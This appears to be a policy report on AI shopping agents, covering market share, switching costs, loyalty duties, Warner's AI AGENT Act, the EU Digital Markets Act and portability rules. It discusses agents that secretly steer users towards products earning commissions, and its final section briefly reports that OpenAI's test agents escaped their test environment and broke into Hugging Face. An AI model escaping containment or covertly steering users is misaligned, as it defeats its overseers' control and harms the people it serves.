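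Market shares have changed a great deal. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received about 87 percent of visits to AI chatbot sites in January 2025 and about 65 percent a year later, while Gemini's share rose from around 6 percent to more than 20 percent. ChatGPT's fall below half in Sensor Tower's figures and Muse's lead on Black Friday are further evidence of this change.

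None of this shows that many people changed provider. Suppose a market has 100 users and 80 of them use agent A. If 100 more people arrive and 20 of them choose A, its share falls from 80 to 50 percent even if no one leaves. Something like this probably happened to ChatGPT, which gained users in a year when its share fell. It had more than 900 million weekly users in March, according to PPC Land, and now has about 1.2 billion. Some people did delete ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, but the product they left was mostly a chatbot rather than an agent that buys and books.

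Having two agents also does little for sellers unless people use both for the same purchase. In the earlier example of a seller that earns $20 on each sale, an agent can charge up to $20 if the seller would lose all of the agent's buyers by refusing. Suppose a fifth of those buyers have a second agent and consult it for one purchase in ten. A seller that refused could then keep only 2 percent of these sales, so the highest commission falls to $19.60. If all the buyers consulted a second agent for half of their purchases, it would fall to $10.

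### Trying a chatbot and handing over the accounts

A user who gets a bad answer from ChatGPT can ask Gemini for free, but giving a second agent the ability to act is harder. The user has to connect their accounts again, perhaps pay for another subscription, and trust another company with their email and money. If both agents have the same passwords, a thief can steal them from either one. The agents can also duplicate each other's actions, for example by each booking a new flight when one is cancelled.

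Using a second agent only to check the first, as the campaigner might with her trains, avoids most of this. ChatGPT doesn't need access to any account to check whether a kettle Muse found costs less elsewhere. Frequent checks could catch a good deal of steering, but people use agents largely to avoid this kind of work, and a check can't recover a restaurant table that somebody else booked while the user was comparing.

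On an optimistic reading of the evidence, no agent has secured a lasting lead. A company with no agent on sale in August placed most agent orders by the end of November, and the import tools for Claude and Gemini exist because providers expect to win people from each other. A provider that wants its rivals' users has a reason to make joining easy, even if no provider makes leaving easier. Few people have had time to become dependent on an agent, since Muse is three months old and its typical user has probably linked only a few accounts.

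The pessimistic reading is that these figures describe people choosing their first agent, which is the easiest time to choose. Switching could be harder after two years of standing orders and linked accounts, but there are no data on this yet because no mass-market agent has existed that long. Search is a discouraging precedent, since most people kept a default search engine that they could have changed in a minute.

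The pessimistic reading seems more likely to hold for some purchases than for others. A new agent needs only a card and an address to buy headphones, so a provider that overcharges headphone sellers or misleads their customers risks losing the business. Replacing an agent that also renews prescriptions, manages train tickets and pays for school meals is harder, because the new one would need access to a dozen accounts and a long list of instructions. The user may therefore keep the old agent even after noticing that it has become worse at buying headphones.

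## What law and system design could change

Where users can't easily leave a provider, laws could forbid it from treating them badly, and better system design could make bad treatment harder. But following rules takes money and lawyers, which Meta has and a start-up may not, so a badly designed rule could protect the largest providers from competition.

No single rule covers every problem. Banning secret commissions wouldn't stop Amazon from blocking an agent, and an agent with a legal right to enter Amazon's store could still take commissions at its user's expense.

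### A duty of loyalty and how to prove a breach

Hubbard wants AI agents that do the work of human agents to have a *duty of loyalty*, a duty to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must put a client's. According to the Open Markets Institute, Hubbard's report also allows a weaker alternative, in which an agent may work for a company as long as its users understand that it does.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, divide the duty into four obligations for the companies that build and run agents:

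- They must disclose commissions and other business ties that could influence the agent.
- They must not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm those users.
- They may use data from a task only to carry out that task, unless the user agrees to more.
- They must get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as financial ones.

American courts probably wouldn't create this duty themselves. Under agency law, a client controls what the agent does, but a ChatGPT user doesn't control OpenAI. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to pass a law, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance where companies already owe similar duties. A law limited to those sectors would cover an agent that promotes payday loans, but not one that picks a $45 kettle over an equally good one for $35.

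Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would cover shopping, on 21 July 2026. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would forbid agents to put their own interests first or use people's data for advertising, and users couldn't waive these protections. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that broke the rules.

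The FTC would have to do most of the enforcement, because someone who overpays by $10 for a kettle is unlikely to notice and even less likely to sue. Suppose a provider earns an extra $4 on each of a million steered purchases and has a one in ten chance of getting caught. Steering stays profitable on average unless the fine exceeds $40 million, ten times what the provider gained. Warner's bill allows penalties for each affected user, which could add up to that much.

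Even if the law punished disloyal agents, disloyalty would be hard to prove. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) points out that an agent that honestly mistakes what a user wants may look just like one that favours the provider. If the buyer of the $45 kettle once bought an expensive toaster, the provider can say the agent inferred a taste for good kitchenware. Goodman adds that nobody can yet get a reliable account of why an agent did what it did.

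An investigator might not need that account. With access to the provider's systems, the FTC could run the same 20,000 requests twice, once with the information about commissions and once without. If the expensive kettle wins 60 percent of the time in the first run and 50 percent in the second, the information about commissions caused the difference. This wouldn't work if the provider had trained the model on which answers earned the most, because the model would favour the kettle in both runs. The FTC would need the training records to detect that.

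Under the bill, independent bodies could certify that an agent meets its duties, and the FTC would then have to presume that it does unless evidence showed otherwise. If providers can choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers will have a reason to be lenient.

A simpler rule would regulate how providers earn money. A provider profits from steering users only when one seller pays a higher commission than another. If it charged users a flat fee and took nothing from sellers, it would have no commissions to gain by steering, and the FTC could check its accounts for payments from sellers without studying the model. Davis Wright Tremaine expects duties like those in the bill to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees anyway. However, many people couldn't or wouldn't pay these charges.

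### Telling users who pays

Disclosure is much easier to require than loyalty, but warnings and "Sponsored" labels did little to protect shoppers in the Kindle experiment. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure fails when people lack the time, attention or a good alternative to act on it, and users of an agent may never see the options it rejected.

If a provider had to publish a file showing the commission on every option its agent considered, a second agent could quickly read it and warn the user. Researchers could also use these files to look for patterns across millions of purchases. An enforcer would check the files against the provider's contracts and payments.

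The FTC already has some power here. Its endorsement guidelines call for companies to disclose business ties that could affect how much weight people give a recommendation, though it's unclear how the agency would apply the guidelines to AI agents. In July 2026, the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* warned that companies may deceive consumers if they steer a model's output against consumers' reasonable expectations.

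The FTC's (2026) proposal is mainly about politics. The agency argues that state laws such as Colorado's push companies to change what their models say for ideological reasons. But the proposal would also seem to cover a provider that advertised the best deals and secretly ranked them by commission. The provider might still avoid a charge of deception by being truthful about what the model is for, so the proposal would require companies to be honest more than to act in users' interests. The FTC took comments until 31 July.

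### Agents that belong to the user

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes removing the conflict of interest through design. It contrasts platform agents, which serve the company that controls them, with *agent advocates*, which represent only the user. An advocate could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, where no provider could secretly change its instructions or read its shopping history.

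Agents that act as advocates for their users need capable models that no platform controls. Most people would still get an advocate from a small company, but that company shouldn't depend on a model rented from OpenAI, which could withdraw access. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democracies to fund public models and affordable computing power. They also want open technical standards and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out.

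Kapoor and colleagues consider several objections to building advocates, agents that are loyal to their users. People may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, as most already do with chatbots. A company that starts with loyal agents may later find disloyal ones more profitable. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet also often failed. They reply that agents have an advantage those projects lacked, because an advocate can combine several services for its user without waiting for anyone else to join. They also see a spectrum between platform agents and advocates, so moving part of the way towards advocates would still help.

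The technical obstacle to building an advocate has shrunk since 2025. In the TERMS-Bench bargaining test, a model that anyone can download did almost as well as the best one. Funding may be the greater obstacle. Meta can give Muse away because it expects fees from sellers, but an advocate would need paying users or public funding.

A market of many small agents would also need ways to establish trust. Kapoor and colleagues propose *credentials* that show what an agent can do and who is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats linking actions to particular agents and users as a basic function. Enforcers would need such links to know whom to pursue. Kapoor and colleagues also propose *clearinghouses*, independent services that check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.

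They doubt that clearinghouses would become new platforms, because each would do only one job. But they compare clearinghouses to today's payment systems, and Visa and MasterCard seriously damaged WikiLeaks even though they do little more than move money. There would have to be several clearinghouses, and agents would have to be able to switch between them.

### Access for agents and for sellers

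Warner's bill would also give people a right to send an agent of their choice to large platforms. Goodman reports that the June draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers. These platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms, as they would the user, and couldn't favour their own agents. A platform that turned an agent away would have to report this to the FTC, and the refusal could be reviewed. Amazon could no longer block Muse merely because it didn't want outside agents. Smaller sites would keep their right to refuse agents.

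Under the bill, agents would use a separate interface built for them, which lets a platform verify their identity and revoke their access. The bill doesn't address agents like Comet, which operate the user's own browser.

Current American antitrust law offers little help to blocked agents. FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* explains that the Supreme Court lets companies choose whom to deal with in nearly all cases. An exception may apply when a company ends an existing profitable arrangement, but Amazon never had one with Muse. European competition law gives blocked agents more protection, and Meta faced action under it after shutting rival assistants out of WhatsApp.

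FBT Gibbons suggests distinguishing a real security rule from an excuse by asking whether the platform applies it to everyone. An investigator could send Amazon's own agent and a rival through the same checks and compare how often each fails. A platform that had to admit agents could also try to evade the requirement by charging them fees. In December 2025 a federal appeals court found that Apple had evaded an order to allow purchases outside its App Store, partly by charging a 27 percent commission on them.

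Sellers may need access to agents too. A rule could cover entry to the consideration set, meaning the products an agent chooses from. This would be more realistic than a right to appear in every answer, since an agent may show only three products. The provider would publish its entry requirements, apply them equally, and give reasons when it removes a seller. A competition authority could test compliance with two similar shops, one with a commercial deal and one without. If the first enters the set in 400 of 1,000 relevant searches and the second in only 200, the provider would need to explain the difference.

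Open protocols would make access cheaper for both sides, but no one would have to use them, and a provider that controls the standard can write it to favor itself.

### Neutral treatment by model companies

A start-up that rents its AI model can also lose access to it if the supplier cuts it off. In 2025, Windsurf's AI coding tool used Anthropic's Claude by default. After the press reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, in a deal that never went through, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd "to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

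In *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt University proposal, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) use this case to argue for a rule like net neutrality, which stops internet providers from favouring some websites over others. A company that rents out models couldn't unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, speed or access, or favour its own products. It could still charge more for faster service and refuse to serve criminals. The draft text also forbids the company from charging fees for switching models or using a customer's confidential data to compete with that customer.

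Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have protected Windsurf. Anthropic could reply that a customer about to join its main competitor isn't similar to its other customers. A court would have to decide, but a customer that merely competes with Claude would have a strong case.

The FTC, another federal agency, state attorneys general or customers could enforce neutrality. Evidence of a violation would be easier to get than evidence of steering, because two customers can compare their prices and response times. But the rule wouldn't govern how ChatGPT ranks restaurants. It would protect companies that build agents, and would help sellers and users only if those companies then offered them something better.

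### How the Digital Markets Act applies

The EU's Digital Markets Act already limits some of these powers. It places duties on gatekeepers that the European Commission can enforce without proving that each practice harms competition. The duties apply only to listed types of service, such as search engines and operating systems. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper if it is very large and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

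The Act is better at stopping existing gatekeepers from shutting agents out than at regulating agents that become gatekeepers themselves. It already covers Android, iOS and Windows, whose owners must let users remove any preinstalled agent that isn't essential and must give outside agents the same access to a phone's features as their own agents get. The Commission has opened a proceeding to specify how this applies to Gemini's rivals on Android. It also wants Google to share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbots that offer search.

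If the danger comes from the agent itself, the Commission first has to place the agent in a listed category. "Virtual assistant" fits best. The Act defines it broadly enough to include software that carries out tasks, although its drafters were thinking of voice assistants. The choice of category matters because each brings different duties:

| If the agent counts as a | It can't rank its owner's services first | Users can change its default services | Rivals get equal technical access | Sellers get fair terms of access |
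|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search engine | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Web browser | No | Yes | No | No |
| Operating system | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Designation as a virtual assistant would therefore help users and rival services considerably but leave a gap in protection for sellers. The ranking rule also requires fair and transparent conditions, so it might cover commissions from outside sellers as well as self-preferencing.

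The Act may also undercount an agent's business users. For a virtual assistant, it counts developers who make their software available through the assistant. A shop may not count if an agent visits its ordinary website, so an agent could buy from 50,000 shops and still appear to have few business users.

The Commission can designate a company that doesn't meet the thresholds by weighing its position as a whole. It did this on 8 December 2026, when it made Amazon and Microsoft the first gatekeepers for cloud computing (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The investigations began in November 2025, and the companies have six months to comply (Data Governance Signal, *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*). That adds up to almost 19 months, which is slow when Muse gained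 its first 10 million users in about six weeks.

In its first review of the Act, published on 27 April 2026, the Commission concluded that the Act "remains fit for purpose" and declined to add a category for AI or to designate the leading assistants. FBT Gibbons expects today's rules to apply until at least the next review, in 2029. The Commission can still designate an agent before then under an existing category. On 8 December, Ribera promised more investigations of AI and cloud services, according to *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* (Stanciuc, 2026).

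The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, thinks that adding the missing category to the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) would not solve the problem. Its paper *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that lawmakers built the Act around older platforms such as Google and Amazon, which can favour the many services they own. OpenAI could become a gateway to shops without owning one. AI companies also have weaker network effects than social networks, and newcomers have done well against established companies. ICLE therefore wants a separate framework for AI, and warns that strict rules could discourage experiments before the market has settled.

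ICLE is right that a ban on self-preferencing leaves out much of what an agent could do. But older platforms matter more than its argument suggests. It says Meta had invested less in AI than the most successful newcomers, yet Meta's Muse later led in agent orders on Black Friday. ICLE also concedes that the Act exists because ordinary competition cases often come too late, and they could come too late for agents as well.

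### Existing law in France and Britain

The Autorité de la concurrence prefers to start with the laws Europe already has. Companies and other groups it consulted mostly wanted stable rules, and new ones take a long time to write in a field that changes every few months. Its July opinion makes six recommendations:

1. Authorities should fully apply existing law and try guidance before new rules. Any new rules should come from the EU.
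2. They should watch large companies' investments in rival agent developers, whether people can really choose an agent other than the preinstalled one, and how agents rank services.
3. They should watch the online marketplaces that distribute AI models, and the Commission should consider bringing these under the Digital Markets Act.
4. Consumer authorities should help people compare offers, enforce the law and study how agents work.
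5. Companies should make their services work with outside agents and let users move between agents without losing much.
6. Standards for agentic commerce should be open, and no dominant company should control them.

Under most of these recommendations, authorities would pay attention and companies would cooperate. That is reasonable for a country where the authority found no agent that could complete a purchase, but companies have little reason to follow the fifth recommendation if they would lose customers by doing so.

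The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is less confident in existing law. It tested the law of England and Wales, including data protection, consumer, contract and human rights law, against scenarios involving AI assistants. *Advanced AI Assistants*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, quotes the institute's conclusion that the law gives "insufficient protection" against likely harms. Several laws apply to each scenario, but none was written for assistants, and together they leave some harms uncovered.

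The two findings are compatible because the French authority mainly asked whether competition law can deal with powerful companies, while the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what happens to people harmed by an assistant. The institute also studied assistants in many human-like roles, so its conclusion isn't specifically about shopping. The institute plans to propose remedies. Britain's competition authority can already impose rules on companies with "strategic market status", a designation it gave Google for search in October 2025. That decision covered Google's AI search answers but not its Gemini assistant.

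### Making it easier to leave

In 1996, Americans gained the right to keep their phone number when they changed companies, which made switching much easier. Warner's bill applies the same idea to agents. But switching agents could mean moving hundreds of preferences, permissions and standing instructions rather than a single number.

A useful portability rule would test whether people can switch agents successfully, rather than whether the export file is complete. A regulator could ask 100 volunteers to change agents, time them, and check a week later whether regular orders, such as contact lenses, still arrive and the old agent has stopped placing them. If the move takes three hours and a fifth of the instructions fail, the provider hasn't complied. The rule would also have to cover the new provider, because it may be the one that can't read the instructions. Easier transfers could also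 let a thief who gets into an account copy years of personal history at once.

The evidence for choice screens is weaker. In the search engine experiment, asking people to choose led few of them to switch to Bing, but paying Google users to try Bing won many of them over. A phone could offer a trial of a second agent, with the user's preferences already copied to it. The Commission could enforce this under the Digital Markets Act if it designated the phone owner's agent, and it could measure how many people tried another agent and stayed with it.

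### Reasons, appeals and a telephone that someone answers

A provider that closes someone's account should have to say why and let a person review the decision. EU law already requires many online services to do this when they suspend users, though it's unclear which AI agents it covers. A consumer authority or an ombudsman could enforce such a rule by checking a sample of closed accounts.

When an agent books the campaigner on a late train, nobody tells her of a decision she could appeal. She would need the agent's record of the trains it found, and Warner's bill would give users a record of what their agents did. If the record lists an earlier train with free seats, she has evidence that the agent passed it over. If it doesn't, a regulator could compare it with the railway's own records.

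An appeal to the provider wouldn't help when a government has ordered the refusal. The French judge who lost his hotel booking knew exactly why, but only a court or the government, not Expedia, could change the outcome.

Regulation can also give governments new power over AI agents. In 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies, and Goodman warns that the FTC is now less independent than it would need to be to run a registry of agents. A president who could have an agent removed from the registry could put pressure on its provider. The FTC should therefore have to publish its reasons for any removal, and the provider should be able to appeal quickly to a court.

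The most dependable protection against refusal may be a channel that doesn't need an agent. The law could require doctors, railways and public offices to keep a telephone line or a counter open. In the earlier example, a doctor's office paid someone $150 a day to answer three calls. If ten offices shared a receptionist, each would pay $15. Health and transport regulators could enforce the requirement by calling and timing how long it takes to get an appointment. They would also have to check that callers get appointments as early as agents do, because a phone line is little help if it offers only the slots left over next month.

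### When one remedy makes another problem worse

*Open access can weaken security.* In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Warner cited the attack when introducing the bill that would require platforms to admit agents. The bill allows security checks and lets platforms revoke access, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't settle how much required access would expose platforms to attack. The bill also sets no rule for who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

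Open access could also lead more agents to compete for scarce tables. If Resy had to admit every registered agent, it would lose its simplest way to block those that check constantly for openings. It could still limit every diner to one check a minute, by hand or by agent, which would reduce traffic without favouring anyone's agent. Where restaurants allocate tables by lottery, checking more often doesn't improve a diner's chances. A law that opens booking sites to agents should therefore let restaurants choose how they allocate tables.

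A neutrality rule that works for companies renting a model could do harm if lawmakers applied it to an agent's recommendations, because users need the agent to favour some sellers over others. A diner with a nut allergy, for example, wants it to favour restaurants that can serve them safely. A rule could forbid ranking by what sellers pay and still allow ranking by what the user wants, but a provider could then claim that almost any ranking reflects the user's wishes. Investigators would again have to distinguish honest guesses about those wishes from favouritism.

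*Compliance costs favour large companies* when every agent has to meet the same requirements. Warner's bill sets a minimum size for the platforms that must open up, but an agent with 10,000 users would have to register just as Muse would. If certification took two engineers six months, it would use a tiny share of Meta's engineering time but an eighth of a year's work at a start-up with eight engineers. A public body could reduce this work by offering free tests and ready-made record-keeping software.

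Some duties could apply only to large providers. Rules on fair ranking could start at a few million users, because a smaller provider has little power over sellers. Security rules need to apply from the start, because an attacker who breaks into a badly protected agent with 10,000 users can empty 10,000 bank accounts. The ban on secret commissions should also apply from the start, since it costs an honest start-up almost nothing to obey.
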